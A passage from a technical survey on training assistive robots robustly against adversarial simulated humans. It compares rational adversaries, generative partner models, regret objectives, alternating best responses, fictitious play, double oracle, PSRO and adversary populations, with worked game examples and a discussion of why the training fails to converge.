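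If θ_R, θ_H and θ_M are the parameters of the robot, the human and the manipulator, and U is the human's own reward, the two updates are

$$\theta_H' = \theta_H + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_H} U(\theta_H, \theta_M), \qquad \theta_M \leftarrow \theta_M - \eta \nabla_{\theta_M} J(\theta_R, \theta_H'),$$

with α and η as the step sizes. The first lets a copy of the human take a learning step with the manipulator. The second pairs that copy with the real robot and changes the manipulator so that the lesson would have cost the robot more. It has to differentiate through the human's learning step, which makes the estimates noisy and the training slower. The real human then takes an ordinary learning step with the manipulator. The robot keeps its usual goal throughout, and the researchers discard the manipulator at the end.

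The simulated human does a small part of its training with the real robot and the ordinary shared reward. This part has a weight of 0.1 to 0.15 in the larger games. Without it, the human might do badly with the robot just because the two had never trained together. If the weight is too high, the manipulator loses its influence.

The table gives results from a version of STORM in which the agents can't see each other's position. One rational attack lowers the victim's reward directly. The other maximizes the gap between the victim's reward and that of a second agent that learns to work well with the attacker.

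| Training of the victim | Reward in training | Plain attack | Rational attack on reward | Rational attack on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rational adversarial | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational, trained on the gap | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The rationally trained victim's score of 0.88 shows little about its robustness. A victim trained only by self-play scored 0.96 under the same attack, so the attack was weak, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that it finds weaknesses inconsistently. Under the attack on the gap, which is more informative, the rationally trained victim scored 0.72 and the self-play victim 0.16. Both attacks left the rationally trained victim with more than the 0.65 it was earning at the end of training, so neither had found its worst case.

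In Overcooked, two cooks trained by self-play earned a reward of 240 together, and each had come to rely on the other moving clockwise around the kitchen. The rational adversary moved counterclockwise, which works well with a partner who does the same, and the reward fell to 4.6. A robot could learn from such a partner because it is possible to adapt to a different direction.

As written, though, the condition still allows refusal. Suppose the imagined robot never moves and the reward depends only on washing. The arm stays dirty whatever the person does, so every human policy is a best response, including refusal. The algorithm probably avoids this in practice, because a human who earns the same reward for every action has nothing to learn, so the manipulator cannot teach refusal. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training converges to truly rational policies, so a designer should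 still check for refusal.

The condition can also be too strict. In another of their matrix games, the partner has one option worth 1 whatever the victim does and two others worth 0.9 or 0 depending on the victim's choice. A rational partner always takes the first option, so the victim never has to prepare for the other two. But real people often settle for an option worth 0.9, particularly when they are tired or in pain.

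Whether jerking the arm away is rational depends on the reward. If only washing counts, pulling away rarely helps. If the reward also penalizes painful force, pulling away is the best response to a robot that presses harder after the first painful touch. The adversary is then allowed to pull away from a gentle robot too, roughly as someone might after a bad experience with their last helper. But once pain counts, it is also a best response to a robot that always hurts never to let it near.

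Two changes to the condition would help, though Lauffer and colleagues didn't test them. The designer could accept only imagined robots with which the human gets a reasonable amount of washing done, which would exclude both the motionless robot and the one that always hurts. The designer could also let the human fall short of the best response by a set margin, such as 0.1, which would allow the options worth 0.9.

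### Searching a model of plausible partners

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the adversary chooses a partner from a learned model instead of directly controlling the partner's actions. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had proposed this kind of model in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* because simulated partners usually fail to cover the range of strategies real people use.

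The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on 100,000 recorded Overcooked games between simulated cooks. An encoder compresses a game τ into a short list of numbers z. A decoder takes z and the game so far, and predicts the cook's next action. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tau) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

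The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the cook's actions. The second term keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a standard bell curve, so that a z drawn from that curve produces a new but believable cook. β sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers then freeze both networks. The adversary π_A receives a random z and changes it to π_A(z), and the decoder plays the resulting partner. In its minimax form, the objective is

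$$\max_{\pi_R} \min_{\pi_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[J(\pi_R,\; p(\cdot \mid \pi_A(z)))\big].$$

The frozen model may well rule out a cook who deliberately blocks the plates, but it can still produce an idle one. Chaudhary and colleagues say it cannot simulate self-sabotage because it was trained only on cooperative play. When they trained with the minimax objective, however, the adversary stayed mostly in one region of the model, where the partners earned little and one of them stood still in a corner.

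Their full method, GOAT, uses regret instead of worst-case reward. With this change, the search moved from region to region as the robot's side adapted, and the resulting agent did better than the minimax version. Forty people played Overcooked with GOAT and five other agents. In the more complicated of two kitchens, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method, and in the other there was no significant difference. The earlier method draws its partners at random from the same kind of model, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of searching against sampling. The results suggest that searching helps when there are several good ways to do the task.

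For a robot that washes people, what the simulated person can do would depend almost entirely on the training data. A model trained on sessions without flinches is unlikely to produce one. In RIGID, the adversary can still choose a jerk if the damage outweighs the penalty, but a frozen decoder does not gain a movement it never learned, however damaging that movement would be. Chaudhary and colleagues trained their model entirely on simulated cooks, so it may lack habits that only real people have.

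A designer sets this limit by choosing the recordings and β, and by keeping the adversary's z within the region that the recordings occupy. The decoder may output nonsense far outside that region, and the adversary's training would push z there.

### Counting only what a better robot could have done

Regret leaves the partner's movements alone and changes how the robot's failures count. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, define it as the gap between the best possible result with a given partner and the result the policy actually gets:

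$$\text{Regret}(\pi_R, \pi_H) = \max_{\pi'_R} J(\pi'_R, \pi_H) - J(\pi_R, \pi_H).$$

Training then looks for the robot policy that minimizes the largest expected regret over all probability distributions on a fixed set of partners. If no policy could work with a partner, the robot does as well as any policy could, so its regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that partner.

The brace-and-push game shows the effect when the person can also walk away. Subtracting each entry from the best entry in its column gives the regrets.

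| | Human pushes left | Human pushes right | Human walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot braces left** | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Robot braces right** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column no longer matters. If the robot braces left with probability p, its regret is 0.5(1 − p) against a left push and 0.6p against a right push. Both equal about 0.27 at p = 5/11. Among people who stay, this mixture has a worst-case success rate of about 0.53, compared with 0.58 for the mixture that maximizes that rate. Minimizing regret lowers worst-case success a little because regret measures each failure against what was possible with that person.

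Villin and colleagues compared the two objectives in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. With its worst partner, the policy trained for worst-case reward scored 3.00 points and the regret-trained policy scored 2.26. But the worst-case policy's largest regret was 9.00, against 3.79 for the regret-trained policy. The worst-case distribution had concentrated on a partner who always defects, so the policy had hardly practised with cooperative partners and responded badly to them. A robot that trains only with the most hostile patient could respond badly to cooperative patients for the same reason.

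In a cooking game, the result was mostly the opposite. The table gives the reward with the worst partner, averaged over two kitchens and three training runs.

| Training objective | Familiar partners | Unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 225 | 66 |
| Regret | 144 | 65 |
| Average over partners | 97 | 34 |

Regret may have performed weakly for two reasons. Computing it requires a best response to every partner, and Villin and colleagues could only approximate each one with a separate training run. They also assumed that no partner was a complete saboteur, which removes the main reason for using regret. If a designer has already ruled out partners who refuse to cooperate by other means, worst-case reward may be the better choice, and it takes less computation.

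GOAT pairs each simulated partner with a copy of that partner and treats their result as the best the partner could achieve with anyone. The idle cook scores nothing with its copy, so the adversary gains nothing by picking it, even in a kitchen where a good partner could make the soup alone. This shortcut isn't available for robots that wash people, because a patient's policy can't operate the robot's arm. A designer would have to train a separate robot for each simulated patient. These robots would also learn to wash patients who lie limp, so training would include passive patients, as it should.

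For the person in pain, regret measures only the avoidable part of the failure. If a robot that lets go ends the session with −2 points and one that holds on ends with −10, holding on has a regret of 8. A person who refuses from the start produces no regret, provided that every robot earns the same with them. Regret is also zero when a jerk is so fast that any robot would hurt the person. This is a weakness, because the designer needs to know about such a case, perhaps to slow the arm down or fit softer parts. Villin and colleagues recommend worst-case reward for tasks where falling below some level is unacceptable, such as surgery.

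Villin and colleagues also prove how much a robot can lose with a partner just outside the training set. If the partner's action probabilities differ from a training partner's by less than ε in total at every moment, the robot's reward differs by less than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \varepsilon\, T^2\, r_{\max},$$

where T is the number of steps and r_max the largest reward in one step. Over 100 steps with rewards of at most 1, even ε = 0.01 allows a difference of 50 points when the most the robot can earn is 100. The bound is pessimistic. In the prisoner's dilemma it allowed a loss of 11.25 points, and the worst-case policy lost nothing with 512 new partners. Still, it can't help with the jerk. A person who always pulls away when it hurts and one who never does are at the maximum distance of 2, so practice with one guarantees nothing about the other.

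It may be better to build the jerk into the body model than to let the adversary control it. The simulator could pull the arm back when the force on a sore spot passes a threshold, much as *Assistive Gym* adds a tremor regardless of the human policy's actions. The adversary would choose the spot and the threshold but couldn't trigger the reflex itself, so the reflex would be rare with a gentle robot and frequent with a rough one. Like the person's muscle strength, the threshold would need a lower limit, or the adversary would set it to zero.

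## Training by alternating best responses

Once the designer has settled the simulated body and its limits, training can start. It alternates between the robot and the human:

1. Pretrain the robot with a cooperative human until it does the task reliably.
2. Freeze the robot and train a human, within the limits, to lower its reward.
3. Freeze the human and train the robot against it, usually with some ordinary humans mixed in.
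4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. One pass through both is a *round*.
5. Stop when new adversaries no longer do much damage, and choose which robot policy to keep.

In the pseudocode below, H0 is the cooperative human, w is the share of practice reserved for ordinary humans, and draw(list) is a rule for picking a stored opponent. The simplest rule is to always pick the newest.

```
R ← train a robot with H0
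robots ← [R];  humans ← [H0]

repeat:
    # adversary phase: all robot policies stay frozen
    A ← train a human, within the limits, to minimize
        the reward of robots picked by draw(robots)
    if A does less damage than H0: train A for longer
    add A to humans

    # robot phase: all human policies stay frozen
    R ← train a robot to maximize its reward, with H0 in
        a share w of sessions and with humans picked by
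        draw(humans) in the rest
    add R to robots
until new adversaries barely lower the robot's reward

return the stored robot policy (or mixture) with the best worst case
```

### Two versions from 2017

Pinto and colleagues ran a simple version on their hoppers and walkers. Both networks started from random parameters. Each phase lasted a set number of updates, and each network resumed from where it had stopped. The procedure kept only the newest network on each side and returned those two after 500 iterations, or 100 for the cart and pole. They trained 50 robots per task, each from a different random seed. On the four harder bodies, the average reward was higher than with ordinary training, even in tests without disturbances.

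Ogunmolu and colleagues used best and worst responses to plan a single path, a problem in which each response has a formula. A simulated KUKA youBot, a four-wheeled robot with an arm on top, had to drive to within 10 centimetres of a box while an adversary disturbed it. The method starts with a guess at 150 steps of robot commands u and disturbances v, and simulates the resulting path. Near that path, it treats the physics as linear and the cost as quadratic. It then works backwards from the last step and solves for the best small change to each player's input:

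$$\delta u_t = g_{u,t} + G_{u,t}\,\delta x_t, \qquad \delta v_t = g_{v,t} + G_{v,t}\,\delta x_t.$$

Here δx_t is the robot's distance from the simulated path, each g is a fixed correction, and each G adjusts for drift. The robot's and adversary's best changes depend on each other, so the method solves the two equations together. It simulates the path again with both changes and accepts the result only if the cost changed by more than half the amount the approximation predicted. It stops when the predicted change in cost is small.

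A weight γ penalizes the adversary's effort. With γ between 1.5 and 10, the robot drove smoothly to the goal. Its path became disturbed at 0.001 and below, and under 0.00001 the method converged to a meaningless solution. The minimax version took 5 to 7 iterations, compared with 3 or 4 without an adversary. This takes little computation, but the result is a locally optimal plan for one drive. The linear approximation would also fit poorly where a robot arm touches and leaves a person's skin, because the forces change abruptly there.

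### Choices within a round

Without pretraining, the robot starts with random parameters and fails with every partner, so the adversary's reward hardly depends on the adversary's actions. But a robot pretrained with a cooperative partner learns habits that suit that partner, and a short phase of robot training may not undo them.

The length of each phase is harder to choose. Training to a full best response takes a long time, but it gives a usable estimate of the robot's worst-case reward in every round. Switching after a few gradient steps saves computation and keeps the two players closely matched, but the designer never learns how bad the robot's worst case is. For a driving task, *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) includes one scheme with a single adversary update per robot update and another with three.

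An adversary phase can also be too short to produce an effective adversary. In *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, Ahuja (2026) alternated training in Battleship, where one player hides ships and the other shoots until it has sunk them all. The hider can place ships at random, so a best-response hider must be at least as hard to beat as random placement. After phases of 50,000 steps, the trained hider was easier to beat than random placement in four of nine rounds. A single run with 200,000 steps produced a hider that was harder to beat, but only by a tenth of a shot in games of about 90 shots. Each figure comes from 50 to 100 games, so some of these differences are probably noise.

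The same check works for a simulated patient and costs little. If the cooperative human π_0 satisfies the limits and the adversary π_H is within ε of a best response, then

$$J(\pi_R, \pi_H) \le J(\pi_R, \pi_0) + \varepsilon.$$

Ahuja derives a similar check for the other phase. Let Δ_adv and Δ_ord be the changes in the robot's reward with the adversary and with ordinary humans over one robot phase. If the robot ends within ε of its best response to the mix it practised with, then

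$$(1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{ord}} \ge -\varepsilon.$$

A drop in performance with ordinary humans is therefore acceptable if the gain against the adversary is larger after weighting. If the weighted sum of the two changes is clearly negative, the robot phase has failed.

Each new adversary can start from the previous one's parameters or from scratch. Starting from the old parameters is faster, but the adversary may keep refining its old attack after the robot has learned to handle it, and so end up weak. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the drawback of starting from scratch: the policy may have to relearn much of its basic behaviour in every round. A sensible compromise is to start each adversary from the cooperative human's parameters, so that it can already move its arms, and to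 use several random seeds.

Old practice data are less useful than old parameters because the data come from play against an opponent that has since changed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which covers adversaries that corrupt the robot's observations, notes that earlier alternating methods took twice as many training steps and could use only on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh experience.

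### How much practice to keep with ordinary humans

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a policy that practises mostly with hostile partners can do badly with cooperative ones. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* describes an earlier attempt to make policies in simulated two-player robot games more robust by training them further against one adversary that had already been trained. The resulting policy coped with that adversary but did worse against its original opponent, and a newly trained adversary could still beat it. In the itch task, He and colleagues saw a related loss. A robot trained with randomized human policies succeeded 83% of the time with more natural humans, compared with 100% for the ordinary robot.

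In the brace-and-push game, the effect of w can be worked out exactly. Suppose the ordinary human always pushes left. For any p of at least 4/11, where p is the probability of bracing left, the adversary pushes right, and the robot's average success in practice is

$$w(0.4 + 0.5p) + (1-w)(0.8 - 0.6p).$$

This decreases with p if w is below 6/11 and increases with p if w is above it. With up to 54% ordinary practice, the robot's best policy is still the minimax mixture, because the adversary can offset the extra left pushes by pushing right more often. At 55%, the best policy is to brace left every time, and worst-case success drops from 0.58 to 0.2.

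A real task is unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, but the example suggests that a moderate share of ordinary practice may reduce robustness only slightly. Ahuja used ordinary practice for half of the training. Another option is to penalize the robot for departing from its original behaviour. According to Czempin and Gleave, Kuutti and colleagues (2021) did this for a driving policy that had first learned by imitation.

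### Which stored opponents to train against

The draw rule has a large effect on the result. Three schemes differ mainly in this rule.

| Scheme | A new policy trains against | What it stores | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-opponent alternation | The newest opposing policy | One policy per side | The last robot policy |
| Fictitious play | All past opposing policies, equally often | Every policy | An equal mixture of all robot policies |
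| Double oracle | The minimax mixture of stored opposing policies | Every policy and a payoff table | The minimax mixture of stored robot policies |

In the brace-and-push game, each scheme starts with a human who pushes left and a robot that has learned to brace left. The robot gets no extra practice with ordinary humans.

Under **latest-opponent alternation**, the two sides enter the cycle described earlier. The robot braces to the right after an odd number of rounds and to the left after an even number, so its worst-case success rate is 0.4 or 0.2, depending on when the designer stops.

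In **fictitious play**, the simulated human responds to the average of all past robots, and the robot responds to the average of all past humans. The human pushes right whenever the past robots brace left more than 4/11 of the time. The robot braces left whenever the past humans push left more than 6/11 of the time.

| Round | New human pushes | New robot braces | Left braces in store | Worst-case success of the mixture |
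|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 1 of 3 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Left | Right | 1 of 4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | Left | Left | 2 of 5 | 0.56 |
| 5 | Right | Right | 2 of 6 | 0.57 |
| 6 | Left | Left | 3 of 7 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Right | Right | 3 of 8 | 0.58 |

The individual robots still switch sides, but their average converges to the minimax mixture. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this happens in every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Progress is uneven, though, and the average never drops a policy, so the naive robot from pretraining still makes up one-eighth of it after seven rounds.

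**Double oracle** fills a table with the success rate of every stored robot against every stored human, solves that small game exactly, and adds each side's best response to the solution. Suppose it starts with a robot that braces left and a human who pushes left, which gives a success rate of 0.9. The human's best response is to push right, so that is added to the table, while the robot's best response is to brace left, which is already there. In the enlarged table, the human's best choice is to push right, so the robot adds bracing right. The table now contains the whole game, and its solution is the 4/11 mixture. The procedure stops because neither side can improve on the resulting success rate of 32/55.

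Double oracle may do worse on a real task than in this small game, because here it found the answer only after adding every available action. Lanctot and colleagues explain that the method always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but in the worst case it has to enumerate every strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is an example of this worst case. The method is useful when only a few policies matter.

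### Policy-space response oracles

A neural network has far too many possible policies to enumerate, and no exact best response is available. Lanctot and colleagues therefore replace the exact best response in double oracle with reinforcement learning. Their method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), repeats the following steps:

1. Run simulated sessions between each pair of stored policies and record the average rewards in the payoff table.
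2. Use the table to give each stored policy a probability.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the store.

The second step can use any rule to set the probabilities. Assigning probability 1 to the newest policy gives latest-opponent alternation, equal probabilities give fictitious play, and the table's minimax solution gives a learned double oracle. When each side has K policies, adding one to each side requires filling in 2K + 1 new table entries, or 21 when K is 10.

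The minimax solution can give some stored policies a probability of zero. A cooperative human is usually the easiest partner, so the robot might never practise with one again. Lanctot and colleagues worry more generally that responses to an equilibrium won't work in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. They set a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1) for each policy, where γ here is the amount of forced exploration. For an assistive robot, this minimum has much the same effect as w.

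PSRO has a parallel version called *deep cognitive hierarchies*. The designer fixes the number of levels in advance, and each policy trains in its own process against periodically refreshed copies of the opponents at lower levels. With ten levels and two players, 20 processes run at once instead of ten rounds in sequence. The copies are always slightly out of date, so the result only approximates PSRO. The parallel version also avoids a payoff table that grows as Kⁿ for n players, but this hardly matters with one robot and one human, since the table has only K² entries.

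Lanctot and colleagues tested these methods on grid games and poker. Later work has tried to reduce the resources PSRO needs. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train with less experience, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the game simulation.

### Why a mixture is awkward on a physical robot

Fictitious play and double oracle return several robot networks, each with a probability, but a physical robot can make only one movement at a time. Averaging the networks' outputs doesn't work, because the average of bracing left and bracing right may be a brace in the middle that resists neither push. Drawing a new network at every step would make the arm jerk between plans.

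The robot could instead draw one network before each session and keep it. But the person may work out which one it is within a minute, and the guarantee of 0.58 holds only if they can't. That figure is also an average over draws. In 4 sessions out of 11 the robot braces left, and a person who pushes right in those sessions gets adequate support only 20% of the time. Whoever approves the robot for use would have to test every network in the mixture, including those with a poor worst case on their own.

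Training one last robot against the minimax mixture of humans produces a single network but doesn't preserve the guarantee. Both braces do equally well against that mixture, so training doesn't favor the one with a worst case of 0.4 over the one with 0.2. Better sensing may help more than randomizing, since a single policy that senses the push before bracing can guarantee 0.8.

### Populations of adversaries

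A designer can also train one robot policy against several adversaries at once. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate why one adversary may not be enough with a robot walking east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. If the adversary picks a random direction at every moment, the gusts cancel out. Training the robot for a steady wind from either side requires at least two adversaries, one that always blows from the north and one that always blows from the south.

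Their method starts n adversaries from different random parameters. For each practice run it picks one at random, and that adversary adds its own action, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum, to the robot's. After a batch of runs, the robot and all the adversaries update together, each adversary learning only from its own runs. This is the few-steps form of alternation, without long frozen phases. The objective is

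$$\max_{\pi_R} \min_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi_R, \pi_i).$$

No term in the objective rewards the adversaries for differing from one another. Any variety comes from their random starts and from the weaknesses the robot develops when it adapts too closely to one of them.

The researchers then tested robots against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against the others, while robots trained with three generally did well against all of them. The researchers also changed the friction of individual body parts and measured the average reward over ten seeds.

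| Simulated body | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population helped a great deal on the hopper and very little on the ant. Domain randomization, which varied mass and friction directly, did slightly better than the population on the hopper and clearly better on the ant. But it failed on the half-cheetah, where the robot learned to do well only at low friction. These friction tests measure how well the robots handle altered physics, not their worst-case reward.

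On the hopper, results got worse with more than three adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the adversaries were undertrained, because the total amount of practice was fixed and each additional adversary left less for the others. Czempin and Gleave instead trained every opponent for as many steps as the main policy, so using n opponents multiplies the total by n + 1. Their opponents differ only in random seed. The method alternates between training all of them against the frozen main policy and training the main policy against all of them.

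The experiments used two simple games, neither of which involves a robot. In Laser Tag, two players try to hit each other with light beams on a grid, and the populations ranged from 20 to 80 opponents. With 80, a new attacker needed almost twice as many steps to beat the main policy as to beat a policy trained by self-play. Attackers that kept training still won on average. In Simple Push, where one player has to work out which of two landmarks the other is heading for, two opponents worked as well as sixteen. The researchers suggest that the number needed depends more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on the size of its state space.

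For a washing or dressing robot, three fully trained adversaries seem a better starting point than twenty weak ones. Vinitsky and colleagues don't know why populations of adversaries help. The populations may approximate a mixed strategy, or they may just make it more likely that one adversary is strong. If mixing is the reason, a single simulated human that receives a random number at the start of each session might work as well, since it could learn a different attack for each number. Vinitsky and colleagues raise a similar possibility but don't test it.

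### When to stop and which policy to keep

Exact best responses would give the designer a stopping rule. Let σ_R and σ_H be the current robot and human, either of which may be a mixture. If V* allows mixtures too, then

$$\min_{\pi_H} J(\sigma_R, \pi_H) \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; \max_{\pi_R} J(\pi_R, \sigma_H).$$

After seven rounds of fictitious play in the brace-and-push game, the lower limit is 0.575 and the upper limit is 0.6. More training could therefore raise worst-case success by at most 0.025, and stopping would be reasonable.

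With learned responses, the measured gap can be too small, because a weak adversary makes the lower limit too high and a poorly trained robot makes the upper limit too low. If the measured lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than sampling noise, the robot, the adversary or both need more training. Before relying on a small gap, a designer should estimate both limits again with new policies trained from several random seeds.

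The reward during training is a poor guide to which robot to keep. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high reward may only mean that the adversary was weak, and a low reward may only mean that the robot was weak. They instead chose their training settings by average reward on a separate set of friction and mass changes. To select for worst-case reward, a designer can score every stored robot against every stored human, then train new adversaries against the best few. It also makes sense to reject any robot whose success with ordinary humans falls below a set level. In the brace-and-push game, scoring the robots against every stored human picks the one that braces right, with a worst case of 0.4, even if the alternation ended on the one that braces left.

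## Why the alternation can fail to converge

In the brace-and-push game, alternating exact best responses form a cycle, but the robot's success rate rises in every robot phase, from 0.2 to 0.8 in one and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the next. A plot of only the robot's phases would look like a series of successful training runs.

But the robot isn't improving. Choosing a brace by coin toss would guarantee 0.5 without any training, more than either brace guarantees on its own. The phase that ends with the highest score, 0.9, leaves the robot with the more exploitable brace. A rising training curve is therefore no evidence about exploitability.

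Averaging the scores over the whole cycle doesn't reveal the failure to converge. The four scores average 0.575, almost exactly the game's value of 0.58, although the players are never near the minimax solution. In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Zhou and Wei (2026) bound the total shortfall from the game's value over many episodes, but they warn that a small total doesn't certify that any pair of policies is close to equilibrium. To check that, a designer needs the gap between the upper and lower limits in the stopping rule, which is zero only at an equilibrium. At the four points of the cycle, the gap is 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5.

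Four causes of failure are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same jagged curves. The training may cycle, the objective may have no stable point, the trained responses may be far from best responses, and the robot's estimates of future reward may be out of date.

### Cycling

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, show the same problem in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With exact best responses, each player's probability of showing heads flips between 0 and 1 forever. They then alternated for ten rounds in four games, including Pong, the strategy game StarCraft II, and You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. None settled on a fixed pair of policies. They also point out that beating the newest adversary doesn't necessarily make a policy stronger than its predecessor, since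 the new policy may have become weak again against an older adversary.

Smaller updates seem an obvious fix. Let the robot brace left with probability p and the human push left with probability q. The success rate is then

$$J = \tfrac{32}{55} + 1.1\left(p - \tfrac{4}{11}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{6}{11}\right).$$

If both players take small gradient steps at the same time, p and q slowly spiral away from the minimax point. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by about 1.2% per step until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. If the players take turns, the spiral becomes a closed loop, so p and q no longer drift away from the minimax point but still never reach it.

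The alternation does work at unequal speeds, with the robot changing p only slightly in each round while the human finds a full best response. Suppose p goes up by 0.01 when the human pushes left and down by 0.012 when the human pushes right. A robot that starts by always bracing left gets close to 4/11 after about 53 rounds and stays there, even though the human still switches sides in nearly every round. Its worst-case success rate is then within 0.01 of the optimum.

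The robot has to be the one that learns slowly. If the human learns slowly and the robot finds a full best response each time, the human's probabilities settle near the right values, but the robot keeps jumping between its two braces.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) proved in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that, in many-step games, two players who each follow their own policy gradient approach the minimax solution if one learns much more slowly than the other. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and the guarantee concerns the slower player's policies on average over training, so the last policy could still be bad. For a neural-network robot, the practical equivalent is a short robot phase followed by a long adversary phase, so every small improvement takes a lot of computation. Fictitious play and populations of stored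 opponents address the same problem by slowing the opposition's changes instead.

### Softening the responses

Another way to damp the cycle is to stop either player from committing fully to its best response. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does this for a simulated car. Its method, ADV-0, alternates between a driving policy and an adversary that controls other traffic. The adversary should ideally choose a movement Y with probability

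$$P^*(Y) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(Y)\, \exp\!\big(-J(\pi_R, Y)/\tau\big),$$

where P_prior describes ordinary traffic and τ is called the temperature. Suppose a swerve makes up 1% of ordinary traffic and costs the car 3 points more than anything else does. At τ = 1, the adversary swerves 17% of the time, and at τ = 0.5 it swerves 80% of the time. As τ approaches zero, it picks the worst movement every time.

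The adversary can't sample from this distribution directly, so a pretrained model proposes several candidate movements, and a quick calculation estimates how much each would harm the car's performance. Training on pairs of candidates then makes the adversary more likely to produce the more damaging one, and these preferences are updated as the car improves. The driving policy trains with any standard method while the adversary stays fixed.

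The paper's theory concerns an idealized version of this softened game. The brace-and-push game shows why softening can produce convergence, at least when both players soften. If each player chooses each of its two actions with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's score divided by τ, a change in one player's probabilities causes only a limited change in the other's. At any τ above 0.275, each full round shrinks the difference between any two starting points. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same point from any start.

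That point isn't quite the minimax solution. At τ = 0.3, the robot ends up bracing left 42% of the time, which guarantees a success rate of 0.55 instead of 0.58, a small loss in exchange for stability. Lowering the temperature gets closer to the true worst case, but the cycle returns just below τ = 0.27.

Softening only the human at τ = 0.3 doesn't make the alternation converge in this game, because a robot that gives an exact best response still jumps between its braces. The jumping stops only when the human's temperature exceeds 2.2. By then the human pushes almost at random, and the robot braces right every time. The contraction argument therefore may not apply when only the adversary is softened.

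### Objectives with no stable point

In some games, no pair of deterministic policies is stable. Suppose a robot supports a forearm at a point x, where 0 is the wrist and 1 is the elbow, and the person presses down at a point y. The robot's loss is (x − y)². Its best choice is the middle, which limits the loss to 0.25. But under alternation, the robot moves to where the person last pressed, the person then presses at the opposite end, and the loss rises to 1 each time. Even if the robot starts in the middle, its next update moves it to one end.

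Such an equilibrium is guaranteed only under further conditions. The standard one is that the objective is *convex-concave*, meaning that the robot's reward is concave in the robot's choice, like a hill with one top, and convex in the person's choice, like a valley with one bottom. The forearm game meets the first condition but not the second, since the person does best at either end and worst near the robot's hand. The person would have to randomize between the ends to keep the robot in the middle. For neural-network policies, neither condition normally holds.

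Guo and colleagues designed their method, PATROL, for games like this. It keeps K robot policies and K opponents. In every iteration, each robot policy trains for a while against whichever stored opponent currently does it the most harm, and each opponent trains against the robot policy that does the most harm to it. At the end, PATROL plays the stored robot policies and opponents against each other and returns the strongest on each side. The aim is to shrink the gap between the best that one side can do and the worst that the other can inflict.

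The researchers compared PATROL with fictitious play and three versions of self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. They used seven small games whose equilibria they had worked out. Counting both players in each game gives 14 cases. PATROL reached the known equilibrium in all 14, while none of the older methods converged in more than 5.

In the hardest game, the first player picks x between −50 and 50 to minimize x³ − 9x² − 2x³y², and the second picks y to maximize it. The paper lists x = 6, y = 0 as the equilibrium, with a value of −108. Small changes to x make the value worse for the first player, but with y still at 0, moving to x = −50 gives −147,500, which is far better. As printed, the listed point is therefore only a *local* equilibrium. Gradient training against a simulated person has the same limitation. It can show that no small change to the person's behaviour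 would hurt the robot more, but it can't rule out that a completely different behaviour would.

PATROL's convergence proof also needs strong assumptions. The value function must be smooth, the learning rate must stay within certain bounds, and K must be large enough that the strongest stored opponent is as harmful as a true best response. The last assumption removes most of the difficulty, and the experiments used K = 2. One step of the proof relies on an inequality that holds for concave functions but not in general, so the claim for non-concave games looks unproven.

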